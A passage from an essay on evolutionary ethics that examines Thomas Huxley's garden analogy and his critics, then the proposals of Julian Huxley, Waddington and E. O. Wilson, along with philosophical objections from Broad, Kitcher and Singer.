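The best-known illustration of Huxley's view is the garden in the *Prolegomena*. His study in Eastbourne looked out on the Sussex downs, where grass, weeds and gorse had competed for thousands of years. Three or four years earlier, someone had walled off a patch of this land, cleared it and planted a garden. Plants on the downs had to suit the conditions, but the gardener changed the conditions to suit the plants he wanted, giving each one enough space and food and protecting it from frost. If he stopped, weeds would choke his plants and the walls would crumble, leaving only their foundations within a century or two.

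Huxley distinguished selection from the struggle for existence, which many of his contemporaries confused with it. Selection requires only that some varieties breed and others do not, so gardeners can improve plants without a struggle. They turned wild kale into cabbage by keeping the varieties they liked and destroying the others. A gardener can choose which plants breed with an ideal of use or beauty in mind, whereas drought and frost kill plants without any aim.

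Huxley then imagined English colonists arriving in Tasmania. They clear the native vegetation, drive out the animals and bring in their own crops and livestock. An administrator as superior to them as they are to their cattle takes charge. He exterminates or excludes the native people, then protects the colonists from one another with laws and from the weather with houses, drains and roads. But the colonists multiply until there is not enough food, and the struggle for existence threatens to begin again. A purely scientific administrator would kill the sick, the old, the deformed and the excess infants, as a gardener pulls up surplus plants, and let only the strongest breed.

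Huxley rejected this policy for two reasons. First, he thought nobody was clever enough to carry it out. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out the ones who would become useless or vicious. Second, he thought sympathy held human societies together. People who got used to putting the weak to death would soon have little sympathy left, and only self-interest would then restrain them.

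Huxley raised no similar objection to the destruction of the native people. By the 1830s, violence, disease and forced removal had nearly destroyed the Aboriginal population of the real Tasmania, but in his example Huxley treats the islanders as part of the wild nature that threatens the garden. He recommends restraint only among the colonists. The comparison with a garden gives no reason either to limit that restraint to them or to extend it to others.

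The *Prolegomena* also argues that self-restraint has limits. If Huxley put himself in the place of a man who had robbed him, he would wish above all to avoid a fine or prison, so a strict follower of the golden rule could never punish anyone. Huxley adds that a gardener who treated slugs as he would like to be treated in their place would soon have no garden. In the preface to *Evolution & Ethics and Other Essays* (1894), which contains both the *Prolegomena* and the lecture, he wrote that a society without self-assertion will fall to outside enemies and that one full of it will destroy itself. This is much more moderate than the lecture, where he said that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to the conduct that succeeds in the struggle for existence.

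### Where moral knowledge comes from

In the lecture, Huxley said that evolution gives us no better reason for preferring good to evil "than we had before". He seems to have thought that we already had some reason, but he said little about what it was. His comparison with beauty suggests that we recognise right and wrong by intuition. He also wrote warmly about the Stoic idea that pure reason commands people to love one another. An anonymous reviewer in *The Oxford Magazine* took him to believe in a moral law that reason can discover independently of experience. According to Goslee, Huxley said this reviewer was about the only critic so far who had understood what he meant.

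The *Prolegomena* gives a different account of conscience, close to Darwin's. Human beings imitate one another and pick up other people's feelings without meaning to. Huxley doubted that any philosopher could know a street boy despised him and not feel some irritation. From childhood we judge others by our own sympathies and ourselves by theirs, until we cannot imagine certain acts without disapproval. Huxley called the conscience that develops this way "the man within", a phrase he borrowed from Adam Smith.

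This may explain how people acquire moral beliefs, but by Huxley's own first charge it cannot show that the beliefs are correct. Huxley makes the difficulty worse elsewhere in the *Prolegomena*, where he imagines a drone with a taste for moral philosophy. The drone sees worker bees begin a life of ceaseless toil as soon as they leave their cells, and concludes that each must have an eternal moral principle within it. A biologist would say that the struggle for existence had produced an automatic mechanism. But a person who trusts intuition about right and wrong reasons much as the drone does, and Huxley does not explain why that person should be more reliable.

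The Catholic biologist St George Mivart thought he could fill this gap. In his review of the lecture, he argued that Huxley's moral ideal was in human beings but did not come from them, and he took this as support for his belief that God had given them conscience. The conclusion does not follow, because people might reach moral principles by reasoning or by working out terms on which they can live together. But Mivart was right that Huxley had not said where his ideal came from. In a letter of December 1894, Huxley proposed that students of ethics should first work out how people will in fact behave and leave the problem of "ought" until later.

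His call to combat the cosmic process depends on solving this problem, because we have evolved both kind and cruel impulses and have to know which ones to resist. His two charges do not require a solution, since one can show that an argument for generosity is bad without having a better one.

### Are human beings not part of nature?

Most of Huxley's critics objected that human beings and their morality are products of nature. Huxley had admitted this in a note to the lecture (note 20 in his *Collected Essays*, note 19 in the first printing). He wrote that, "strictly speaking", social life and the ethical process are part of the general process of evolution, like the herding habits of many animals. He compared the ethical process to the governor of a steam engine, which regulates the engine's speed and is also one of its parts.

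Spencer replied in a letter to the *Athenaeum* in August 1893, asking what ethical man is a product of, if not the cosmic process. He also cited passages from his own books to show that he had long supported social restraints on the individual, and that he had described parental altruism as having been no less essential than egoism since life began. An anonymous reviewer in the same journal had already objected to Huxley's comparison of ethics to an engine's governor, because a governor helps the engine run well and does not work against the whole machine.

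In the *Prolegomena*, Huxley answered that he had spent thirty years insisting that human beings are as much a part of nature as the humblest weed. If it was illogical to say that the garden and the wild nevertheless oppose each other, he was "sorry for logic". The claim is not illogical, because one part of nature can oppose another. Evolved creatures built the Forth Bridge, yet every breeze strains it a little, and a man can pull a rope in opposite directions with his two hands. Spencer's question is a difficulty only if "cosmic process" means everything in nature. If it means the struggle for existence, as it usually does in the lecture, Huxley can say that evolution produced creatures able to restrain that struggle among themselves.

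A better objection is that the struggle itself may have produced the restraint. Huxley mentions in his note that love and fear already limit self-assertion in animal societies, and the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin had answered one of Huxley's earlier essays with many examples of animals helping one another. Much as Darwin had, Huxley accepts in the *Prolegomena* that the most orderly and loyal tribes would tend to outlast the rest. This contradicts his claim that virtue is in all respects opposed to success in the struggle, though he can still say that law and morals suppress the struggle between members of the same society.

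### Stephen on humanising the struggle

The critic Leslie Stephen developed this objection in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), published in the *Contemporary Review*. He argued that Huxley had made the animal world sound more brutal than it is. A wolf has no idea what a sheep feels, so it is no more ruthless in eating a sheep than the sheep is in eating grass. The wolf also depends on sheep, since wolves that ate every sheep would starve. A bird that sits on her eggs risks her life for her young, and the species would die out if birds didn't do this. In Stephen's view, human beings extended such alliances from the family to whole nations. As an example, he said he refrained from scalping the first man he met in the street because he did not expect the man to scalp him.

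Stephen thought that morality proper begins when people want others to be happy for those others' sake. He granted that this was a new principle, but he called it a development of the older process, because people now do deliberately what animals did without knowing the reason. This account is plausible for parental care but less convincing for mercy to a defeated enemy or help for strangers who can never repay it, because it is hard to find animal behavior from which such conduct could have developed.

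He went on to argue that people cannot abolish the struggle, because the planet can support only a limited population. They could only "humanise" it, by suppressing the unfit as gently as possible and letting intelligence and justice decide the outcome instead of violence. Applying this to colonised peoples, he condemned the methods Spaniards and Englishmen had used in America, but thought the more civilised race would inevitably have an advantage however humanely it behaved. He also remarked that all the people living there a century earlier would be dead by now anyway. The same is true of the people living in London a century earlier, and it would not justify taking London from their descendants. The outcome also depended more on violence than he supposed, since the settlers took the land by force, and a gentler policy might have left much more of it to its inhabitants.

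Stephen was also inconsistent about his standard. He wrote that the struggle belongs to an order of facts to which moral words do not properly apply, but he also said that he would reject any rule of conduct that could be shown to weaken the vitality of the race. The second claim makes survival value the test of which rules are moral, so Stephen would have to give up a rule against enslaving one's neighbours if a people needed slaves to stay strong.

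### Seth on better and worse

The philosopher Andrew Seth thought Huxley was right on the larger point, despite a technical error. In *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), Seth agreed with Huxley's note that ethics belongs to nature as a whole, and thought Huxley had weakened his position by apparently denying this in the lecture itself. But he thought Spencer and Stephen used "nature" in two senses, first a wide one that includes human beings, and then a narrower one that covers everything else, whose laws they used to explain human beings. Seth preferred Matthew Arnold's view. When the French writer Ernest Renan observed that nature does not care whether a man is chaste, Arnold replied that human nature cares a great deal.

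Seth also corrected Huxley's statement that the cosmic process "has no sort of relation to moral ends". Drunkards and gluttons damage their health, so excess carries some natural penalty. Seth found no comparable penalty outside human society for lying or injustice.

He then took the lichen example further and imagined conditions in which people survived better as they lost their moral qualities one by one. Someone who measures good and bad only by survival would have to call this an improvement. Seth asked how Spencer could call some evolutionary changes "retrograde" without a standard independent of survival. Spencer could have answered that his standard was happiness, but someone whose only standard is survival has no answer.

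Seth answered that the moral life is the purpose of the whole universe, and that we can understand nature only by looking at what it finally produces. He admitted that this was more a conviction than a demonstration. Our ability to judge the world by moral standards does not show that the world exists to satisfy them. Huxley thought that people should do right in a universe indifferent to it, and Seth gave no strong reason to think this position unstable.

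### Dewey on fitness in society

The American philosopher John Dewey replied in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) that Huxley's garden shows people using one part of nature to control another. The gardener's plants may be foreign to that plot, but they belong to the wider human environment, and the light and moisture he

provides are common elsewhere in nature.

Dewey agreed with Huxley that what is fittest depends on the conditions, but he thought Huxley had forgotten how much the conditions had changed. Human beings now live in societies, where their environment includes the habits, demands and ideals of other people. In such an environment, Dewey argued, the unfit person is "practically the anti-social". He imagined a chief whose people want to kill the sick and the old to fight their enemies better. The chief tells them that looking after the helpless will teach them foresight and loyalty,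 which will make them stronger in war. Dewey thought this advice both morally good and useful in the struggle for existence.

Dewey also rejected Huxley's treatment of the ape and tiger impulses as enemies. He argued that courage, persistence and even self-sacrifice require self-assertion, so people can turn these impulses to good conduct or bad. He saw the conflict we feel as one between habits that suited earlier conditions and the demands of present ones. Our highest ideals might hinder people millions of years from now as much as the tiger's habits hinder us.

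Dewey's account describes moral effort better than Huxley's does. A quick temper that might once have protected a man among violent neighbours can still help him stand up to a bully at work. But Dewey's account also weakens another of his own criticisms of Huxley. He said that Huxley contradicted himself by claiming both that the struggle for existence had ended within civilised societies and that it remained a powerful enemy. Huxley could reply that the struggle has ended but the temperament it produced remains, which is close to what Dewey says about old habits.

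Dewey's account of fitness is less successful. He uses "fit" to mean suited to present social life, which is different from leaving many descendants. A devoted nurse, for example, may be fit in his sense and have no children. Even in Dewey's sense, the fit need not be good. In a society that depended on slavery, a competent overseer would suit the existing conditions and an abolitionist would threaten them. Dewey might reply that fitness includes being ready for future changes, and that the abolitionist was better prepared for the society to come. But the abolitionist would have been right even if slavery had lasted. Dewey can avoid this problem by counting only a society's better ideals among its conditions, but then he must already know which ideals are better.

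### Is the cosmic process immoral?

In 1988 the journal *Zygon* published a reappraisal of Huxley's lecture, led by the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, who had done much to turn biologists against easy appeals to group selection. Williams defended Huxley but thought he had not gone far enough. Goslee reports that Williams argued Huxley had treated the cosmic process as merely amoral when he should have called it immoral.

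Williams was right that many results of natural selection deserve condemnation. Many animals starve or are eaten alive soon after they hatch, and we can call that very bad without supposing that anyone intended it. But "immoral" normally describes agents who could have acted differently, and selection is not an agent. Stephen's remark about the wolf applies here too. Huxley's earlier view that nature is non-moral is more accurate, and it is consistent with preventing suffering where we can.

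Calling the whole process immoral also makes it harder to explain why we should keep some of its products. Evolution gave us cruelty, but it also gave us the parental love and sympathy on which Huxley's ethical process depends. His instruction to combat the cosmic process is therefore too general to guide anyone. His narrower advice, to restrain the impulses that lead people to hurt one another, withstands the objection that we are part of nature. A society can do this through laws and education, whatever advantage those impulses once gave its members' ancestors.

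## Julian Huxley and Waddington on the direction of evolution as a moral standard

Evolutionary ethics lost most of its following after the First World War. Trench warfare had made it harder to believe that progress was inevitable, and some biologists thought that German Darwinists had encouraged militarism by dwelling on the struggle for existence. In the early 1940s two British biologists tried to revive the subject. Julian Huxley (1887–1975), Thomas Huxley's grandson, had helped create the modern synthesis, which combined natural selection with genetics. C. H. Waddington (1905–1975) was an embryologist and geneticist. Both held that evolution has had a main direction and that conduct is right if it carries that direction further. Few philosophers agreed, but philosophers were still discussing such theories in 1967, when Antony Flew of the University of Keele published a short book, *Evolutionary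 Ethics*.

### Julian Huxley on progress

Huxley divided evolution into three phases. The solar system formed in the physical phase, living things developed in the biological phase, and the "psychosocial" phase began when human beings could pass on experience through speech. In the last chapter of *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he argued that the biological phase had included real progress. He described a series of dominant groups, each with more control over its environment and more independence of it than earlier ones. A mammal, for example, can hunt on a night that would leave a lizard too cold to move.

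Julian Huxley did not think every line of descent had progressed. He thought that no major physiological improvements remained and that only humans could progress further, because each generation could add to what earlier ones had learned. He was so confident of this that he expected people to notice and stop any new animal that threatened their dominance.

Huxley measured progress differently in human history, judging it mainly by the growth of intellectual, aesthetic and spiritual satisfaction, which, as Farber notes, he did not value for any contribution to survival. In his Romanes Lecture of 1943, given fifty years after his grandfather's, he proposed three principles. It is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake. It is right to respect individuals and help them develop as fully as they can. And it is right to build a social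 "mechanism" that will achieve both aims as quickly and efficiently as possible. He thought that a liberal society with good education, individual rights and support for the arts would do this best.

These principles do not support Spencer's opposition to state aid. Julian Huxley thought that human evolution now proceeds through a struggle between ideas and values, so leaving poor people to fail would do nothing to advance it, while a public school might do a great deal. His grandfather, Thomas Huxley, had set ethics against nature and described a gardener who fights the process that produced him. Julian did not need this opposition, because he thought the gardener continues that process by new means. Neither man wanted society to imitate natural selection, but only Julian believed that the direction of evolution gives us a reason to prefer good to evil.

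### Where the feeling of obligation comes from

Huxley also drew on Sigmund Freud's psychology to try to explain why moral duties feel absolute. In his account, a child in its second year loves its mother because she comforts it and is angry with her because she frustrates it. The child deals with this conflict by attaching guilt to its anger and repressing it. Huxley thought this guilt was all or nothing, and that adults still feel some of it when they say they simply must do their duty.

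He said that a mature person adjusts the sense of guilt to reality and does not obey every such feeling. As an example of someone who fails to do this, he gave the Nazi who cannot bear his own guilt, projects it onto Jews and then regards cruelty to them as a duty.

Huxley can criticise the Nazi without much moral theory, because the Nazi's beliefs about Jews are false. A persecutor who had no false beliefs about his victims and only wanted their houses would be harder to criticise. One can call his lack of guilt unrealistic only if one already knows that he ought to feel guilty. As Farber objects, the psychology may explain why people feel obliged, but it does not justify the feeling. Huxley therefore had to rely on his idea of progress to show which obligations are genuine.

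### Waddington's comparison with eating

Waddington set out his theory in an article in *Nature* and expanded it into a book in 1942. A review of *Science and Ethics* quotes a summary by a Professor Bernal, who says Waddington asked why we feel that anything is good and whether there is also a good independent of our feelings. Waddington attributed the feeling to Freud's super-ego, the part of the mind that adopts the parents' demands, and identified the independent good with a direction of change.

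Waddington (1960) gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Ethical Animal*. He argued that human beings have a second method of evolutionary advance besides the biological one, because they can teach and learn from one another. This method requires children to accept what they are told, since a small child can check very little of it. Waddington thought that babies are born able to acquire ethical beliefs but without any particular ones, and that they become "ethicizing" creatures, ready to accept authority, by dealing with the people around them. He concluded that the function of this capacity is to make human evolution possible, by which he meant all the cultural changes, including spiritual and intellectual ones, that separate us from our Stone Age ancestors. We can then judge a moral belief by how well it helps bring about such changes.

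Waddington compared this to judging a diet. A baby first becomes a creature that eats, and later acquires particular food habits. To criticise those habits, we ask what eating is for, find that it makes healthy growth possible, and then check whether the habits produce healthy growth. If someone says he would rather grow abnormally, a nutritionist can tell him that he is out of step with nature. Waddington thought the nutritionist would be reporting "biological wisdom" rather than imposing a personal preference.

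Like Julian Huxley's theory, Waddington's gives no special place to competition, so it does not lead to Spencer's politics. It also makes morality part of how humans evolve, so it leaves no general conflict between morality and evolution like the one Thomas Huxley described.

Most people follow dietary advice because they want to be healthy. A jockey who eats very little to stay light enough to race can accept everything the nutritionist says about his bones and still think that racing is worth it. Even with the comparison to nutrition, Waddington still has to explain why someone who does not care about the course of human evolution should be guided by it.

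A readiness to accept authority helps children learn from their elders, whatever their elders teach. A child who absorbs a code of blood revenge has used it as successfully as one who absorbs a code of forgiveness. Waddington can rank the two codes only by adding that learning ought to serve a particular course of cultural change, and the facts about how children learn do not support that claim.

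### Did the crab parasite regress?

Waddington thought that Huxley had argued in a circle, using his values to find the direction of progress and then using that direction to support his values. Both theories therefore depend on whether anyone can pick out the direction of evolution without first deciding what is valuable. Parasites are a useful test because, as the essay *Reflections on Progress* points out, many organisms progressed for a long time and then regressed into a specialised dependence on other animals.

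*Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives in crabs. Its larvae have limbs and swim freely, like those of other barnacles. The female enters a crab, loses her limbs and grows through its body as a mass of threads that absorb food from its tissues. She has no gut. The crab usually stops breeding, but it cleans and protects the parasite's brood sac as if the sac held its own eggs. Even infected males do this.

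If survival value is the measure, *Sacculina*'s loss of its limbs and gut was probably an improvement, since it saves the food required to grow organs the parasite does not need. Huxley's measure is less definite. *Sacculina* has lost independence, because it cannot live without crabs, but it has gained control, because another animal now feeds it and looks after its young. Huxley can call the change a regression only if he gives independence more weight than control. That would be awkward for him, because human beings have gained control over nature partly by becoming more dependent on one another. Most surgeons could not grow enough food to live on, but we do not think of them as degenerate, because we value the work that this dependence frees them to do.

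Huxley could avoid the difficulty by choosing a more exact measure, such as the range of temperatures in which an animal can stay active. A biologist could measure this without any opinion about its value, and the widest range found in any animal may well have increased over time. Biologists can therefore find a direction in evolution without first judging what is valuable, but they can find many others in the same way. The largest animals have become much larger since animal life began, and one line after another has become parasitic. The measurements do not show which of these trends people should continue. Huxley chose the one that led to human beings, and it is hard to see why he would have done so if he had not already valued what human beings can do.

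Waddington confined his standard to cultural change, so the parasite is not a direct objection to him. But people have developed standing armies and poison gas since the Stone Age, as well as writing and medicine. If all of these count as human evolution, the standard favours cruelty as well as kindness, and if only the good ones count, Waddington has used a moral judgement to select them. A writer in The Spectator (1942) made a similar point about honour and love, arguing that these values are an essential part of the direction that Waddington "postulates but cannot define", so Waddington could not use the direction to explain why they are values.

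The date of Waddington's book suggests a further problem. If Germany had won the war and its system had lasted for thousands of years, later historians might have found that the main trend of human society was towards obedience and racial rule. By Waddington's test, resisting Germany would then have been a mistake.

### Broad's criticism of Waddington

In May 1942, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad chaired a debate between Waddington and the philosopher A. C. Ewing about Waddington's theory. In his published comments, *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, Broad (1942) avoided the word "evolution" because it suggests change for the better, and wrote instead of a "persistent and predominant direction of change". As Broad restated the theory, Waddington claimed that human social relations have changed mainly in one direction, and that the main cause of these changes was people's ethical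 beliefs, emotions and practices. Waddington then added that an ethical belief is correct if it tends to carry the change further or keep it on course.

Broad's main objection was that only this last claim is about ethics and it does not follow from the others, an instance of the is–ought gap. He also did not find the claim self-evident or see how experiments or observation could support it.

Waddington might have tried to support his test with examples of clearly good things that all advance social change in the usual direction. Broad pointed out that this would require people to recognise goodness in some cases before they applied the test, and Waddington seemed to deny that they can. Unless we can recognise goodness independently, we have no evidence that the test is reliable. But that ability would give us moral knowledge that does not come from the direction of evolution, and we could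 use it to condemn that direction.

In the discussion, Waddington replied that his account of child development removed the problem. Broad tried to reconstruct the reply. Ethical feelings become attached to acts that help or hinder a child's relations with its family, so their function is to let people live together, much as the heart's function is to circulate blood. Over all of history, their function is to keep society changing in its main direction. Calling an ethical belief false then means that it fails to perform its function, as an unhealthy heart does.

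Broad left others to criticise this version, but he suspected that the word "function" already implied purpose, and perhaps value. Waddington later defended such ideas more openly, arguing in his lectures *Biology, Purpose and Ethics* (1970) that scientists are wrong to reject the concept of purpose. Even if he was right, he would still have to show that the purpose in question is a good one. The threads of *Sacculina*, for example, perform their function very well, but this gives nobody a reason to help them.

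Broad also doubted that the standard would be useful in practice. He imagined a man with a limited income who must choose between a pension for his old nurse and a better education for his gifted son. It is hard to see how the general trend of social change since the Stone Age could help him decide. Waddington answered that every moral standard is difficult to apply to particular cases, and in 1960 he added that a principle wide enough to cover most of life cannot also be precise enough to end debate. That is true, but as Broad said, the difficulty is a matter of degree. A utilitarian could at least ask how much the nurse would suffer without the money and how much the son would gain from it, whereas a man using Waddington's standard wouldn't know which facts to look for.

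### Objections from other biologists

Two other architects of the modern synthesis rejected the proposal. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson doubted Huxley's account of progress. He saw evolution as opportunistic, with progress in some lines and none in others, and he thought that people had progressed only by a human standard. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky asked why we should assume that a direction "which we have not chosen" is good, even if biologists discovered exactly where evolution was going. He added that people would be free to rebel against it in any case. The freedom to rebel proves little, because people are also free to ignore good advice. But neither Huxley nor Waddington had a satisfactory answer to Dobzhansky's question.

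Huxley could have claimed only that the history of evolution can help people see how to get more of what they already value, such as knowledge, art and the full development of individuals. It shows, for instance, that human beings have changed their lives far more quickly by teaching than by breeding, which is a good reason to spend money on schools. This argument uses evolution only to find the means, and Huxley wanted evolution to support the ends as well.

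Simpson's own ethics came close to Huxley's. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949) he wrote that survival, harmony and the increase of life become ethical principles only if people choose to make them so. He recommended knowledge, personal responsibility, respect for individuals and the fulfilment of their capacities. His view avoids the mistake of treating a trend as a command, but it relies too heavily on choice. If a nation chose conquest as its highest principle, that would not make conquest right, so Simpson would need some other reason for preferring his own list.

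## Edward O. Wilson's proposal to take values from evolved human nature

The American zoologist Edward O. Wilson (1929–2021), an authority on ants, thought that people could find values in evolved human nature. He started from feelings that people already have. Unlike Julian Huxley and Waddington, he did not claim that evolution has a direction we ought to continue, so he did not have to explain why we should follow one trend and not another. Most of his book *Sociobiology* (1975) is about the social behaviour of other animals, but its last chapter, on human beings, set off a long political dispute. He developed his views on ethics in *On Human Nature* (1978), where he recommended three values.

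### Taking ethics out of philosophers' hands

Wilson opens *Sociobiology* by claiming that emotional control centres in the hypothalamus and limbic system flood our minds with feelings such as love, guilt and fear, and that moral philosophers consult these feelings when they try to intuit standards of good and evil. Because natural selection produced the control centres, he concludes that biologists must pursue this fact to explain ethics and ethical philosophers "at all depths". The philosopher Peter Singer (1981) observes in *The Expanding Circle* that over the next 560 pages Wilson gives no hint of how to do this. In the final chapter, Wilson suggests that the time may have come to take ethics "temporarily from the hands of the philosophers" and "biologicize" it.

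Wilson's example of ethics without biology was *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles free and rational people would choose when founding a society from a position of equality. Wilson objected that the result might suit "disembodied spirits" but did not explain or predict anything about human beings. As Singer points out, Rawls was not trying to do either. A theory that condemns bribery, for example, can be sound even if officials keep taking bribes.

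Wilson's complaint would matter if people could not live by Rawls's principles without terrible harm. He later suggested such a harm, saying that Rawls would allow rigid social control to make rewards as equal as possible. Singer calls this a complete misunderstanding, because Rawls gives basic liberties absolute priority and accepts large inequalities if they benefit the worst-off.

### Moral ambivalence

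Wilson thought that selection at different levels had left people with conflicting moral feelings. Suppose an army attacks a man's town. Selection among individuals favours running away, kin selection favours getting his children out, and group selection favours staying to fight. Wilson thought the man might feel all these impulses at once. Fieser quotes Wilson's conclusion that people have to choose between "irreconcilable loyalties" to themselves, their families and their tribes. Spencer had expected such conflicts to fade as sympathy grew, but Wilson saw no prospect of that.

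Wilson also expected moral feelings to differ with age and sex. He argued that selection works more strongly against altruism in young children than in older people, who have already had children and can risk their lives without risking the survival of their genes. He also argued that women have a stronger genetic interest than men in a lasting relationship, because they bear the babies and in the past had to feed them. He called the resulting theory "innate moral pluralism". It holds that no single set of moral standards applies to all populations, or to all age and sex groups within one. He hoped that a full, cell-by-cell explanation of the brain would eventually make possible a "genetically accurate and hence completely fair code of ethics".

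Moral conflict is real, but it is weak evidence for Wilson's account of selection. A man who loves both his children and his town will feel torn when an army arrives, however he came to love them. The inference Wilson draws with the word "hence" is a worse problem. If men on average felt less guilt than women about leaving a partner with a baby, a moral code that matched this difference would be more lenient towards men who left. It would reflect people's feelings accurately, but the women would have good reason to call it unfair.

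### Kitcher's division of the project

In *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that "biologicizing", Wilson's word, covers several projects. Biologists might explain how people came to have moral beliefs, supply facts that help people apply principles they already hold, settle the status of moral claims (for instance, whether any are objectively true), or derive new fundamental principles. Success in one does not guarantee success in another. Kitcher accepted that biology can help explain moral beliefs and inform decisions, but he rejected Wilson's attempts to settle the status of morality and find new principles.

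Wilson's most convincing explanation of a moral belief concerns incest. In a lecture at the University of Michigan, *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), he argued that the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Selection therefore favoured people who learned while growing up to avoid mating with their brothers and sisters, and cultural taboos reinforced the tendency. This explains why siblings seldom want to marry. It explains less well why people condemn other siblings who do, since having no wish to do something, such as eat grass, does not usually make people think it wrong.

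Culture has to supply the rest, and Wilson allowed for this. His best-known statement on the subject is that "the genes hold culture on a leash". They constrain eating and facial expressions tightly, and dress and religious ritual loosely. The constraint exists because, if a custom led people to celibacy or self-destruction, natural selection would favour any inherited tendency to resist it. Wilson is surely right that a community in which nobody has children will not last unless it recruits outsiders. But both slave-owning societies and societies without slaves have lasted for centuries, and the genetic constraints allow most of the moral codes that people argue about.

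### Facts for people who already have principles

Wilson's claims are most useful for predicting the consequences of a policy. In *On Human Nature* he argued that genes contribute to average differences in behaviour between boys and girls. He thought a society could still use quotas and education to bring equal numbers of men and women into every profession. This would end group prejudice and might make the society more productive, but the regulation would restrict personal freedom and prevent some individuals from realising their full potential. Singer imagines a utilitarian feminist who accepts this estimate and settles for equality of opportunity. Another utilitarian might learn how much inequality harms women and become more radical. Both would keep the principle of increasing happiness and change only their view of how to do it. Such advice depends on sound biology, however, and Wilson's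 account of sex differences was controversial.

Homosexuals have few children, but Wilson suggested that genes contributing to homosexuality could spread through kin selection if homosexuals gave their relatives enough help. Homosexuality might then be as natural as heterosexuality, and nobody could justify suppressing it as a violation of natural law. But Singer points out that curing diseases is unnatural too, and nobody thinks it wrong for that reason. The argument that homosexuality should be suppressed because it is unnatural is therefore a bad one, whether or not Wilson's hypothesis is true.

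Wilson also used biology to explain why people neglect the distant future. He thought selection had shaped them to value themselves most, then their close relatives, and remote strangers hardly at all, and to think only a few generations ahead, so they may misjudge the long-term effects of their actions. He imagined a brutal dictator who impoverishes his people and hoards the country's resources for selfish ends, but accidentally leaves a healthy environment to a smaller population. A popular leader who raises living standards might leave overpopulation and exhausted resources. This is a fair warning about consequences, but Wilson added that the dictator may be a hero to his descendants. They could be glad of the healthy environment he left and still condemn him.

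### The three values of 1978

In the last chapter of *On Human Nature*, Wilson looked forward to a biology of ethics that would help people choose a better understood and more lasting moral code. He thought he could already name some of its values, and he called the survival of human genes as a common pool over generations the cardinal one. He argued that each person is a brief combination of genes from this pool. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, so a person inherits, on average, less than a thousandth of their DNA from any one ancestor ten generations back. Our genes came from millions of people all over the world, and in a few thousand years our descendants will be just as scattered. Wilson concluded that anyone who takes a detached view of evolution should consider the future of the whole species, not only that of a family or tribe.

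Singer objects that Wilson's argument derives an "ought" from an "is". Wilson needs a further premise, such as "we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes", and he gives no argument for one. A woman may love her grandchildren because she knows them, without caring what happens to her DNA.

Most people want humanity to survive, but probably not for the sake of its genes. Suppose that over many centuries parents replaced most of the variants in today's gene pool to prevent disease, and their descendants lived long and happy lives. It is hard to see who would have lost anything. Wilson seems to have allowed for changes of this kind. According to *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* in The New Atlantis, he recommended preserving the entire gene pool because we understand human genetics so poorly, and thought the policy might change if we knew much more. Since the policy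 depends on our ignorance, it is a sensible precaution rather than a fundamental value.

Wilson next proposed diversity in the gene pool as a value, because genius and other exceptional qualities come from rare combinations of genes. If a talent required five independent variants, each carried by one person in ten, only one person in 100,000 would have it, and losing any one of the variants would eliminate the talent. In his 1979 lecture, Wilson extended the argument to other species and called the loss of genetic diversity the most serious evil of the twentieth century in the long run.

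Wilson assumes here that genius is worth having and presents diversity as a means to it, so his argument belongs with the advice about consequences. The argument also has exceptions. The gene variant that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain, adds to the diversity of the gene pool, but hardly anyone would regret its disappearance. Wilson could answer that some harmful variants have hidden benefits, as the sickle-cell variant protects people with one copy against malaria. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on preventing deaths from malaria rather than on the value of diversity itself.

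Wilson was more tentative about universal human rights, which he said we might properly regard as a third primary value "because we are mammals". Mammals strive for their own reproductive success and cooperate only as a compromise to get the benefits of group living. Ants reproduce as colonies, and he supposed that rational ants would think individual freedom intrinsically evil. He called our mammalian nature the true reason for the universal rights movement.

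Being a mammal may help explain why people resent being enslaved, but not why they should refuse to enslave others. Human beings were just as mammalian during the thousands of years when slavery was common. A creature that puts its own reproduction first has a reason to demand rights for itself, but universal rights also require it to respect everyone else's. Wilson could reply that nobody can be sure of staying in power, so it is prudent to grant rights to all. But prudence would not protect people who will never be strong enough to threaten anyone, such as the severely disabled, who are among those who need rights most.

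### Can people depart from their evolved feelings?

Wilson knew the objection that values do not follow from facts, but in the 1979 lecture he called the naturalistic fallacy "much less a fallacy than previously supposed". He granted that evolved feelings are not automatically good and that people might agree on moral standards unrelated to genetic fitness, but he doubted they ever would. He argued that a society that departed from its members' innate feelings for long would make them unhappy, and would eventually suffer instability and massive losses of fitness.

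If trying to abolish the family causes unhappiness and instability, that is a reason against it only for people who already want to avoid them. Wilson also wanted people to resist many of their evolved feelings. He listed hostility to foreigners, territorial behaviour and unrestrained reproduction as impulses that had served hunter-gatherers but were now dangerous. He therefore faces Thomas Huxley's problem of deciding which evolved feelings to resist.

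Wilson described this difficulty himself, writing that we have to choose among the brain's innate "censors and motivators" using guides that are themselves among them. This circularity is less alarming than he made it sound. People correct one perception by means of others, as when they measure two lines that look unequal, and they can correct a hatred of foreigners through their sympathy for particular foreigners. But this requires them to compare their feelings and think about them, much as philosophers did before Wilson proposed to replace them.

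### Termite morality

Wilson began the lecture with a fantasy about a civilisation of large, literate termites. Their scholars regard it as self-evident that darkness is lovely, that the caste system is sacred, that workers who reproduce are evil and that personal rights are an abomination. The sick gladly let others eat them. Wilson argued that human morality belongs to one species and occupies a tiny part of the range of possible moralities. He concluded that human beings have no "transcendental guide" to follow.

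Darwin had imagined bees with human minds for a similar purpose. Such examples show that intelligent creatures with different instincts would have different moral feelings, but not that moral claims are only feelings. If a worker termite would ruin the colony by breeding, a human utilitarian could agree with the termites that she ought not to breed, because the same principle can require different conduct from creatures with different needs.

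The claim about philosophers' brains does not settle the matter either, because mathematicians also think with brains that natural selection produced, and this does not make arithmetic a matter of emotion. Wilson would need to show that moral thinking is different, which he later tried to do with the philosopher Michael Ruse. Singer objects that Wilson simply assumes that reason has no significant part in ethics, though a long line of philosophers from Socrates to Sidgwick held that it does. Even a philosopher who begins with a feeling can change her mind when she notices that she condemns in others what she excuses in herself.

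### Singer on learning where an intuition came from

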